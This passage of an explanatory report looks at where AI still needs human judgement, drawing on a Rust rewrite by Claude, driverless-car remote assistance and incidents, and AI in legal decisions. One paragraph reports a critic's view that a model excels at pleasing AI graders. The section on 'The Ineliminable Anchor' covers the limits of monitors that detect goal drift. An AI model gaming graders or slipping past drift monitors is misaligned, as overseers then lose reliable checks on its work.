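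Bun's large set of tests, which make more than a million checks, was already written in a third language, TypeScript, so Sumner could run the same tests on the old program and the new one. Claude kept fixing failures until every test passed on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands, and merged the new code. He still counts 19 regressions (things that used to work and broke), all since fixed. In one case, a line of Zig both checked a result and added a file to a list. The matching line of Rust looked almost identical, but Rust removes that kind of check from finished builds, so the line did nothing in the released program.

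Willison (2026), a software developer, called the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", and much of that sophistication was in how Sumner organized the work. Much of the aim was also already precise before he started, because the old program defined what the new one should do and the tests let a computer check much of that behavior. Claude helped specify the rest, most obviously by drafting the guide and the table. Sumner chose Rust himself, so the project doesn't show whether Claude could have got from "fewer crashes" to "rewrite it in Rust".

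When people have already defined a problem completely, a model may need no help. The logic problem 3-SAT gives a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables, and asks whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every condition is met. Computer scientists had long supposed that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of a faster algorithm in October 2026 without human input. Nobody had to explain what would count as success, because the problem and the running time to beat were both exactly defined. Software can also check the proof of such a result if somebody writes it out formally enough.

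Models can also make some choices about what to aim for. Anthropic describes how Sumner, who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture in number theory that was then unproved. Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half directing about 60 subagents while he sent it little more than encouragement. It came back with a new lower bound, which Sumner had not asked for but Claude recognised as worth having. It had searched 54 papers to make sure that nobody had already found the bound, and it offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check the work. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians then examined it.

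A model can be good at finding rules and still be bad at working out what people want. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty telling what the user wants. He also thinks it is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. This is one critic's impression, though he reports that most other users' feedback was also negative. He adds that people had thought such problems were over, which suggests a fault in this model's training more than a limit on what machines can do.

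### Do people have to supply the aims?

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that human judgement is "an ineliminable structural requirement" of AI systems that serve human purposes. They define an anchor as a point where outside information or a standard that people have authorised enters the system. Their case rests on two mathematical arguments and a premise about authority.

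The mathematics concerns drift, a system's departure from the goal that people set. Suppose a system keeps to its goal in one run and departs from it in another, but both runs leave identical internal records. A monitor that reads only the record has to give both runs the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them. Adding more monitors that read the same record does not help. Li and colleagues give the example of a paper's bibliography, where references to real and invented articles can look equally convincing, and only a search of the literature will tell them apart.

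This is right, but the information the monitor lacks need not come from a person. A program with access to a library catalogue can do the search, while a person with only the page would be as unable to do it as the monitor was.

Li and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will keep its goal forever. Such an algorithm could also decide whether any program will eventually stop, which Alan Turing proved impossible in the 1930s. People have no known method for doing this either. Li and colleagues conclude that since complete assurance in advance is impossible, somebody or something must check the system while it runs, and they work out how often.

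If each step is right with probability at least *p*, given that the earlier steps were right, then a run of *L* steps is entirely right with probability at least *p* to the power *L*. To keep this lower bound at or above a target τ, checks can be at most ln τ / ln *p* steps apart, rounded down. For a target of 0.5, that means a check every 13 steps when *p* is 0.95 and every 692 steps when *p* is 0.999. Li and colleagues accept that the allowed gap between checks grows without limit as *p* approaches 1, so by their own account better machines need fewer checks.

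The checks also have to be reliable. Li and colleagues consider a 100-step task with a check every 13 steps that repairs at least 99 per cent of errors and never spoils correct work. The chance that at least one check leaves an error in place is then at most 3.8 per cent. If the checks repaired only half of the errors, the share that the bank's clerk catches, the upper limit from their formula would be 89 per cent. The formula is the same whether a person or a program does the checking, and Li and colleagues agree that machines can take over the checking once somebody has validated them.

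The remaining argument concerns authority. Li and colleagues hold that only the principal, meaning the person or institution entitled to set a system's goal, may set or change it. A machine can analyse the options and give advice, but the right to decide comes from institutional rules, not ability. This is close to a tautology for systems defined as serving human purposes, and it would not persuade someone who thinks machines should sometimes choose their own goals. It also guarantees less human involvement than the word "human" suggests, because the principal may be an institution, even a company that has automated nearly all of its management.

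The premises also do not show that people must take part in each decision. Li and colleagues say that machines can handle execution, verification and routine decisions. Where software can verify every output, they expect the need for anchors during operation to fall almost to zero, because people will already have contributed by writing the specification. They retain final human sign-off on medical and judicial decisions only where the governing rules require an answerable person.

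People can't just state their aims at the start and leave, because aims have gaps that show up only in use. Sumner did not know that he had to rule out empty functions until Claude had written some. A better model would have guessed what he meant, as most engineers would, but some gaps can't be filled by guessing. Two banks might have the same written policy and identical files of past decisions, even though only one bank's directors would want to be generous to a man who had been nursing his parent. However good a machine was at inferring rules, it could not tell from the files which bank it was working for. In this case the argument about identical records does show a need for people, because the missing information is what the directors want, and the machine would have to ask them. Once it had an answer, it could apply it to every later applicant in the same position without asking the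 clerk.

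## Why do driverless cars still need people to help them?

Taxis with nobody in the driver's seat now carry passengers in many American cities, but the companies that run them employ people to answer questions from the cars. These questions tend to be about things in plain view, such as whether a school bus has its lights flashing. A more capable machine ought to be able to answer them itself, whereas the bank's software would have had to ask the directors how generous they wanted to be, because only they knew.

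Engineers rate automated driving on a scale from SAE International, a standards body. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, explains the upper levels. At Level 2, the driver must stay alert and ready to take over, like the Volvo drivers on the test track. At Level 3, the driver can stop watching in specified conditions but must stay in the seat and take over when alerted. A Level 4 car drives itself without supervision under certain conditions, such as within a mapped area. A Level 5 car would do so under all conditions, but none exists. Waymo, the sister company of Google that runs the largest American robotaxi service, classes its cars as Level 4.

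### How a car asks for help

The industry calls the help these cars get remote assistance. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), it starts when the driving software requests information. A remote agent looks at the scene and answers the question or suggests what to do. The software then uses the advice or rejects it. Agents watch a car only after it has requested help, and Waymo says they do not drive the cars.

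Other companies have similar arrangements. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), if nobody answers one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, says in a letter that its agents approve manoeuvres proposed by the vehicle that fall outside its pre-approved behaviour. The vehicle can still reject, adjust or delay what the agents suggest.

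An agent is in the loop while a car is stopped, waiting for her answer. She has less control than the bank's clerk, who sees every file and makes the final decision on it. The agent sees only the scenes that the software refers to her, and the software makes the final decision.

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* reports that about half worked in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. By November the company had 4,488 driverless cars. If it still had 70 agents on duty, there would have been one for every 64 cars.

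A signal typically takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a Waymo car and an American centre, and 250 milliseconds between a car and a centre abroad. This delay, called latency, hardly matters when a car has stopped and needs guidance, but it matters much more when a person is steering remotely. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, states that Tesla lets its remote operators drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. It also cites research suggesting that remote driving can become dangerous at a latency of 300 milliseconds. A car moving at 10 miles per hour covers about 1.3 metres in that time, so the speed limit makes sense, but Tesla gave the senator no latency figures.

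People disagree about whether Waymo's remote agents are driving too. Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that somebody who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving, even if software turns the wheel. He points out that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a computer. He thinks one could argue that a Waymo drops to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds whenever it asks for help.

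In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith instead classifies the car by what it does while it waits for help. If it keeps moving safely or gets itself somewhere safe, he would call it Level 4. If it pauses in a live traffic lane, which a human driver would not do, he thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label. His test seems more useful here because it measures how well the car copes when no person is available.

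### How often do people step in?

In February 2026, Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often their cars need human help. All seven companies refused to give a figure. Aurora said the frequency varies. May Mobility said its rate changes too quickly for past results to mean much, and that companies measure it differently. The figures would need careful reading, but these are poor reasons to withhold them, since a car that needs help once a month is very different from one that needs it on every trip.

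Waymo's other figures do set an upper limit on how much help the cars get. Seventy agents on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours of work a week. With more than 400,000 rides a week, that is less than two minutes per ride, including the time agents spend waiting for requests. A taxi driver, by comparison, has to be there for the whole trip. The limit is loose, though, because if an answer takes a minute and an agent deals with one car at a time, agents could be answering a question on every ride or on only one ride in fifty.

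The companies also assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Markey doubts this in his report because of an incident in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

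A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped, as Texas law requires, and was the first vehicle to do so. It then sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

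In his report, Markey asks whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had shown her an outdated picture. The licence concern doesn't fit this case well, because Waymo's agents with foreign licences work abroad. The NTSB does not explain in its preliminary account why she got it wrong. The car could reject her advice, but that gave little protection. Its software can reject a suggestion that conflicts with what it has already determined, such as an instruction to drive into a wall. Here it had requested help with something it had failed to determine, so it had little to check her answer against.

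The car had acted correctly before it asked for help, and the agent then introduced the error. One case cannot show whether agents do more harm than good overall, and the companies have not published how often agents correct the cars' mistakes or cause them.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but it sometimes sent a request for a human agent to confirm that this was the safest choice. The company had adopted this precaution when it was running far fewer cars. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that so many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up.

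More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes during the San Francisco blackout, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car in person. Stalled cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Waymo eventually suspended its service.

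A fleet that needs little help on most days can still seize up like this. The companies don't publish how often their cars need help, so suppose that on a typical day each of Waymo's 3,000 cars sends one question every two hours, and that each answer takes a minute. The 70 agents would then get 1,500 questions an hour, which would keep 25 of them busy, and cars would hardly ever have to wait.

Now suppose that something unusual happens everywhere at once, and each moving car sends 2.5 questions an hour. If all 3,000 cars kept moving, they would send 7,500 questions an hour, but 70 agents, taking a minute per question, can answer only 4,200. Cars start to queue. A car in the queue sends no new questions, so the backlog stops growing when only 1,680 cars are still moving, because they send 4,200 questions an hour. The other 1,320 are standing still, 70 of them with an agent and 1,250 waiting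 for one. A car waits about 18 minutes to reach an agent.

The agents can keep up with about 1.4 questions per car per hour, but beyond that, every extra question adds to the queue. A moderate improvement in the software can therefore clear the queue. If the cars in the example could resolve half of their questions without help, about 61 agents would be busy and few cars would wait for long. Waymo took this approach after the blackout, giving its cars information about power cuts so that they would cross dark intersections with less delay.

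The real power cut differed from the example in ways that probably made it worse. It affected one city, not a whole fleet. Smith saw in pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others, so a car could get its answer and still be unable to move. He also suggested that companies may be bad at deciding which requests to answer first. If the power cut had also taken down the mobile networks, no number of agents could have helped.

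Better software may not remove this danger, because a company whose cars ask less often will probably employ fewer people to answer. If the cars in the example asked one question every 20 hours, seven agents could handle a normal day as easily as 70 did before. But if a blackout still drove the rate up to 2.5 questions an hour, seven agents could keep only 168 cars moving. To keep the danger from growing, the cars would have to improve as much in blackouts as on normal days, and engineers have far fewer blackouts to learn from. Waymo reportedly plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). At February's ratio of agents to cars, it would need about 470 agents on duty at a time.

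### Closed lanes and hand signals

In San Francisco, the cars sent requests for help too often. Other failures happened because the software did not detect a problem, or detected it and responded badly.

Waymo began taking passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. In April 2026, its cars in the Phoenix area drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones six times, and on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane (The Washington Times, 2026). Waymo stopped its freeway rides and issued a recall, which for a driverless car usually means a software update. It gradually brought the rides back from late July.

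On 5 November three Waymos entered a construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere but kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

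On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over intersections where officers direct traffic by hand. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that they covered all 4,488 of its driverless cars. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo had fixed the hand-signal fault on 6 November but was still working on a fix for the closed-lane fault. The company said nobody had been hurt and no car had hit anything in the closed-lane incidents.

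A report by NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, gives two causes for the earlier construction-zone recall. Sometimes the software failed to recognise the zone. That failure would not trigger a request for help, so more agents would have made no difference. At other times the software put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. This is closer to an error of judgement than of detection, since a car can detect the cones and still give them less weight than the truck beside it.

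In the hand-signal failure, on 8 May, an officer waved a Waymo to a stop at an intersection, and it stopped. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car rolled forward into a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. The car had read the signal correctly but did not treat the order as still in force once the officer was out of sight. Learner drivers don't need to be taught that such an order still applies, because people have been telling them to wait since they were small.

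*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026) describes another recall, of cars that might slow down but not stop when they detected a lane too flooded to cross on a higher-speed road.

These scenes are unfamiliar to the software but not to people. Most drivers have seen roadworks, and they know what cones are for even when the arrangement is new to them. Waymo seems to have been correcting its cars one kind of scene at a time, and the corrections do not always work. It updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses, but most of the violations regulators are now investigating happened after that update, The Straits Times reports. The fleet was growing, so some increase in violations was likely, but an update that made the cars follow the rule reliably should have prevented most of them.

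### Are the cars safer than human drivers?

Despite these incidents, Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Waymo's latest comparison covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured somebody, 95 per cent fewer than the 58 or so expected of human drivers over the same distance. The advantage has lasted as the fleet has grown. An early comparison over 7.1 million miles, which *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises, found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes.

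Those are the company's own calculations, but IIHS reached a similar result independently in *Rise of the machines*. Its researchers read crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only the crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer of these than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. It had 76 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where there was little data. Waymos also rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often.

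Raw crash counts look more alarming. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, according to the L.A. Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). But it had put many more cars on the road, and the Waymo was standing still in 82 of the 186 crashes reported there in 2026 through early October.

One common objection to the comparisons is that Waymos often drive empty, so there are fewer people in them to hurt (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). They now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. This must make their injury figures look somewhat better, but it cannot explain why Waymos injured pedestrians in 93 per cent fewer crashes, or why they had fewer police-reportable crashes overall, including those without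 injuries.

The other objection matters more for the freeway ban. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers leaves out freeways, and its driverless cars did not use them during the period that IIHS studied. The comparisons therefore provide very little evidence about how the cars perform on the roads from which California has removed them. In *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026), MIT researcher Bryan Reimer also warns that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so data from earlier miles may not apply to its current cars.

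On city streets, though, the evidence that Waymos crash less than human drivers is strong, and it is compatible with their failures at roadworks. People cause many crashes on ordinary roads because they are tired, drunk or distracted. A machine that never gets drunk or drowsy can crash far less on average even if it handles a few unusual scenes worse than a learner would. Crash rates also leave out some harms, such as when a Waymo stops in front of an ambulance without hitting it.

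All of these figures describe cars with people available to help them, so the comparisons cannot show how the software would perform alone. Koopman argues that the combined safety of the car and its assistants is what matters, and for passengers he is clearly right. But to judge whether the assistants could be removed, we would need to know how often the cars send requests for help, and that number is again missing.

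### What would a more general driving system take over?

General AI would probably take over the agents' ordinary questions first, such as whether a bus has its lights on or a lane is closed. Answering these requires understanding the scene, and a system that understood what closing a road means could recognize a closure marked by cones, signs or police cars. AI models have recently become very good at working out the rules of unfamiliar games, but they have more time to do so than a car at freeway speed, which must respond within a few seconds using only its onboard computer.

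A car that has stopped to ask for help has more time, so it may be easier to replace the human agent than to perfect the car. A large model in a data centre could look at the same pictures and answer the same questions. It could also answer thousands of cars at once, which would remove the queue that held up cars in San Francisco, provided that the network was still working. It would only have to be better than the agents, who sometimes miss the flashing lights on a bus. The main risk is that a model trained on much the same material as the car's software would misread the same scenes and confirm the car's mistakes. Waymo could test for that by giving past requests to both the model and its agents.

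Until that works, a company can also avoid difficult scenes. Waymo has taken its cars off freeways. Tesla stops its robotaxis in Austin at 11 p.m. When asked why, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company was trying to make sure its cars do not run over pets that are hard to see at night. A Level 4 car needs less help if its owner narrows the conditions in which it drives, but this also makes it less useful. A more general system would let companies widen those conditions without hiring more agents.

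Some of the agents' work is harder to classify. After a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, an agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. A general AI could make that call and describe what had happened. Whether police officers at the scene would accept its instructions or assurances depends on them and the law. Waymo's American response team handles such contacts, and the company might well keep people in that job even after software could do it.

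Other work is physical. People at the depots vacuum the cars and plug them in to charge. In *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026), a depot worker says that human faeces were not the nastiest thing they had found on a back seat. Better driving software won't clean a car or tow it out of an intersection. Robots might do both one day, but they would need hands as well as intelligence, and they would have to cost less than paying people to do the work.

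Other decisions belong to institutions. California's regulator will decide when Waymo has shown that its cars are fit for freeways, and lawmakers have to settle who is liable when a driverless car hurts somebody. Markey thinks that agents should generally hold an American driving licence, a rule that a model in a data centre could not currently meet. Reimer expects the public to demand cars that are many times safer than human drivers.

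Somebody also has to decide how cautious the cars should be. A car that stops whenever it is uncertain protects its passengers and the people in front of it, but it can hold up everyone behind. Waymo made that choice for San Francisco when it programmed its cars to request confirmation at dark traffic signals, and the patient waiting for the ambulance was among those delayed. Better software would make the cars uncertain less often, but somebody would still have to decide how much delay to other people is acceptable for a small reduction in the risk of a crash.

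## Can a machine decide legal cases that call for judgement?

Lawmakers also have to decide how cautious human drivers should be, and they can write the answer down as a rule or a standard. A speed limit of 30 miles per hour is a rule. Lawmakers fix its content in advance, and a police officer needs only a speed reading to tell whether a driver has broken it. An instruction to drive reasonably is a standard. Nobody knows exactly what it requires until a court considers the circumstances of a particular journey, such as fog, children on the pavement or a passenger in labour.

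*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that rules are clear and predictable but can miss what is unusual about a case, while standards can take account of it but are applied less consistently. The speed limit penalises a man who drives his wife to hospital at 34 miles per hour on an empty road, but allows someone else to drive at 30 past a crowd of schoolchildren. A court applying the standard "drive reasonably" could treat both drivers sensibly. But two careful judges could agree on every fact and still disagree about the husband. The standard does not specify how much a medical emergency counts against a small risk to pedestrians, so the judges have to use their own judgement to decide.

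Even words that look precise can leave room for argument. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an American appeals judge who consulted an AI model about whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The judge found the answer helpful, although the court decided the case on other grounds.

### Federal judges and GPT on the same cases

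Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, of the University of Chicago, have twice given language models cases that federal judges had already decided in experiments. In the first study, *Judge AI* (2025), they gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 judges had decided. The appeal was based on a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, 2025). The experimenters created four versions by varying how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent, meaning earlier rulings on the same point. A judge who cared only about the law would respond to the precedent and ignore the defendant's character.

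Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, whereas the judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students in the same experiment had decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model act more like the judges, but none worked. They concluded that GPT-4o was a formalist, a judge who applies the legal rule and disregards everything else.

They counted this against the model. Cynthia Norton, an American bankruptcy judge, quotes their view that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from rules that would produce bad outcomes. They also argued that professionals are presumably better judges than students, so a model that decides like a student must be the worse judge. That conclusion is premature, because students differ from judges in confidence and habit as well as in skill. The experiment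 also cannot establish whether a judge who lets a defendant's pleasant character affect a question of law is showing wisdom or merely bias.

The second experiment seems to favour the machine more clearly. In *Silicon Formalism*, a later paper quoted at length on Hacker News, Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a task that 61 federal judges had done. Each subject played a judge in Wyoming or South Dakota hearing a claim about a car accident in Kansas or Nebraska, and had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied, which lawyers call a choice-of-law question. Wyoming uses a rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota uses a standard, under which the judge looks for the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, weighing factors such as where the accident happened and where the parties live.

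By the paper's measure, which counts any departure from the law as an error, all of GPT-5's answers were legally correct, against 52 per cent of the judges' answers. The measure is simple to apply in Wyoming, where Kansas law governs an accident in Kansas. In South Dakota, the "correct" answer is the one that a surface reading of the standard suggests, and Posner and Saran acknowledge that a judge who chose the other state's law may have been using discretion that the standard allows. The 48 per cent of judges' answers counted as errors were therefore not all clear mistakes.

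Discretion cannot excuse all of this, though, because the judges departed from the Wyoming rule too. They followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant. Holger Spamann and Daniel Klerman, who ran the original experiment, also found no bias towards the more sympathetic party. In their summary, published in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Lutzi, 2023), they report some bias towards plaintiffs under both approaches. They also report that judges meant to apply the modern standard tended to follow the old place-of-accident rule instead, which looks more like habit than a careful weighing of circumstances.

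GPT-5's perfect score also has limits as evidence. A Hacker News commenter who sounded like a lawyer objected that federal judges leave such technical questions to their clerks and save their own effort for questions without a clear answer. The original study came out in 2023, so it may have been in GPT-5's training data. The experiment also covers only one narrow question, which the scorers thought had a correct answer, so it cannot show how the model would decide a case on which good lawyers disagree.

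### Law, justice and broken promises

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) ran six experiments on cases where the law and fairness conflict. For example, a lease might let a landlord evict anyone who pays late, and a tenant might pay a day late because she was in hospital. They compared three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with members of the public and legal professionals, including judges, across about 50,000 decisions.

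People tended to balance law and justice, but the models did not. When Katz and Zamir told the models to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in their decisions and reasoning. When told to decide on the basis of justice, they disregarded the legal rules. Having to give reasons or seeing precedents affected people's decisions but had little effect on the models. Prompts to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would decide, made the models somewhat less rigid, though still much more rigid than people. The models could evidently identify an unfair result, since they avoided it when that was their only instruction, but they were bad at giving weight to both law and justice at once.

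Models can also disagree sharply with one another about values. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner describes a study he and Matthew Krzus ran at Filevine, a legal software firm. They asked five AI systems whether someone should break a contract to take a better offer if they can fully compensate the other side. A supplier, for instance, might promise goods to one buyer, then get an offer from another that is high enough to leave the supplier better off even after paying for all of the first buyer's losses. Some legal thinkers, following the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, see nothing wrong in this, because they think a contract lets each side choose between keeping its promise and paying compensation. Others think a deliberate breach wrongs the person who relied on the promise.

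Over 158,388 decisions about whether to breach a contract, GPT-5 recommended breach in 100 per cent of cases in the basic condition, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 71.3 per cent and Claude Opus 4.1 in 3.9 per cent. All five systems correctly calculated the price at which breach became profitable, so arithmetic did not explain the differences. A clause that fixed the damages in advance raised the rate of recommending breach by 8.9 percentage points on average, and earlier research had found a similar effect in people. An instruction to act as the client's attorney raised Claude's rate by 24.4 points, lowered Gemini's by 21.0 and did not change GPT-5's, which was already 100 per cent.

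A client who asks whether to keep a promise will get an answer that depends heavily on which software the law firm happened to buy, though the lawyer can ask a second model, and giving advice differs from deciding a case. Rizner suggests that contracting parties who expect AI to help decide their disputes could name a "model of record" in advance.

Human judges also vary a great deal. Manchanda and colleagues analysed 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes most of Houston. A magistrate decided similar cases the same way 76 per cent of the time, but two different magistrates agreed on similar cases only about 55 per cent of the time. Models of two magistrates' decisions gave different results for 94 per cent of defendants aged 24 or under, so a young defendant's freedom could depend on who was on duty. Using the same model in every court would remove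 this variation, but it would also apply one set of values to everybody. Any mistake in those values would recur in thousands of cases, with no judge who saw things differently deciding any of them.

### Is rigidity a fault?

Part of the rigidity comes from the prompt. The models that Katz and Zamir tested switched from deciding by strict law to deciding by pure justice when the prompt changed. But prompting is an unreliable remedy. Posner and Saran could not prompt GPT-4o into behaving like a judge, and the same prompt to act as an attorney had opposite effects on Claude and Gemini.

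Newer models do better on real cases. In *JusticeAxis*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 256 concluded criminal cases from 18 countries, with recordings, images and documents. For each case, law professors and practising lawyers wrote up three judgments: the court's actual decision, one that applied the statute without regard to the circumstances, and one that argued from the story without a proper legal basis. The models got the evidence, candidate statutes and comparable precedents, and had to produce a charge, an outcome, a sentence and reasons. Tu and colleagues then measured which of the three judgments each model's outcome and sentence came closest to.

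GPT-5.6 came closest to the court's decision in 93.75 per cent of the 128 test cases and gave exactly the court's sentence in 85 per cent. Seven of its eight misses were on the rigid side. The four commercial models together missed 53 times in 512 attempts, and 39 of those misses were rigid. The formalism that Posner and Saran found therefore persists, but now in a small minority of cases, at least when the model has precedents to consult.

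Smaller open models usually failed in the opposite way, by arguing from grounds that the record did not support. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, came closest to the court in only 54.7 per cent of cases. Tu and colleagues built a system around it that established each element of the offence separately and supplied lessons about how courts had treated comparable circumstances. With this system, the model reached 85.2 per cent. Without the lessons, its errors shifted towards rigidity. Some of the apparent inability to judge may therefore be ignorance of how courts usually treat such circumstances, which is easier to fix.

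The test has weaknesses. Coming closest to one of three judgments is easier than being right, and because the court's decision counts as the right one, a model that reproduced a court's prejudices would score well. The cases were public, so models may have seen some of the outcomes in training, although Tu and colleagues changed the names and withheld the results. The test is still better evidence about judgement than the usual legal exams for AI, such as LegalBench, which gives each question a single reference answer. The newest models score about 88 per cent on LegalBench, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench leaderboard*.

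Rigidity might also be a merit. Elected lawmakers write statutes, and a judge who sets one aside for a likeable defendant is unfair to the next, less likeable one. This argument is strong for rules but much weaker for standards such as "drive reasonably", because lawmakers who write them deliberately leave the judgement to the court. A model that always gives such words their most obvious reading turns the standard into a rule that lawmakers did not vote for.

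In an April 2026 lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, Posner named three obstacles to replacing judges with AI. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. Courts also work within a complicated set of hierarchies and political pressures that would be hard to reproduce. And models learn from published opinions, which give the official account of how judges decide but leave out much of what influences them.

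The last of these weakens the first, because if judges' published reasons also differ from their real ones, a machine is no worse in that respect. Appeal courts mostly review the reasons a judge has given, not her actual thinking, and they could review a machine's opinion the same way. Posner's remaining objection is about who should decide, not how well they decide. When a case is so close that it could go either way, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

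### Judges who override risk scores

Before deciding on bail or a sentence, many American judges already see a score that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit another offence. The tools that produce these scores are much simpler than general AI, and typically use a few recorded facts, such as age, criminal history and pending charges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research on these scores and find that most come from old statistical methods, not modern machine learning.

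The scores are only moderately accurate. Researchers often grade them by how often they rank a person who went on to offend as a greater risk than one who did not. A coin toss would be right 50 per cent of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report figures between 64 and 73 per cent for six tools for decisions before trial. The scores make enough errors that a judge should have a fair chance of improving on them. She can see signs of remorse or a gang tattoo that the score leaves out, but she can also be tired or read too much into a defendant's manner.

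Judges often override risk scores, and the scores have had at most modest effects on their decisions. There is little evidence about when overriding helps, partly because when a judge jails a man with a low risk score, nobody finds out whether he would have come back to court. A judge may also accept the forecast but depart from the recommendation for reasons of punishment or deterrence. And somebody has to decide whether a 35 per cent chance of another offence counts as high risk, which is a value judgement that a forecast cannot settle.

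One New York study that Manchanda and colleagues cite found that simple models could predict missed court dates better than judges, while jailing fewer people and reducing racial disparities. Their own findings from Houston are more favourable to the magistrates. After the team set aside decisions that fitted no good formula, short formulas reproduced at least 85 per cent of the rest for 17 of the 21 magistrates. The excluded decisions made up between 2 and 33 per cent of each magistrate's cases. The team checked a sample of them against hearing records and arrest documents and found an explanation for every one. Some came from mistakes in the data or charges in other counties, and others from details that the magistrate had mentioned but the database did not contain.

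So the magistrates had been responding to real details of the cases, which is a good reason not to let a formula decide alone. It is weaker evidence that only a person could have noticed those details, because a general AI that read the whole file and listened to the hearing would have had them too. Manchanda and colleagues nevertheless think that people will always be needed to give defendants recourse when the algorithm or its data is wrong.

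### An AI arbitrator with a human signature

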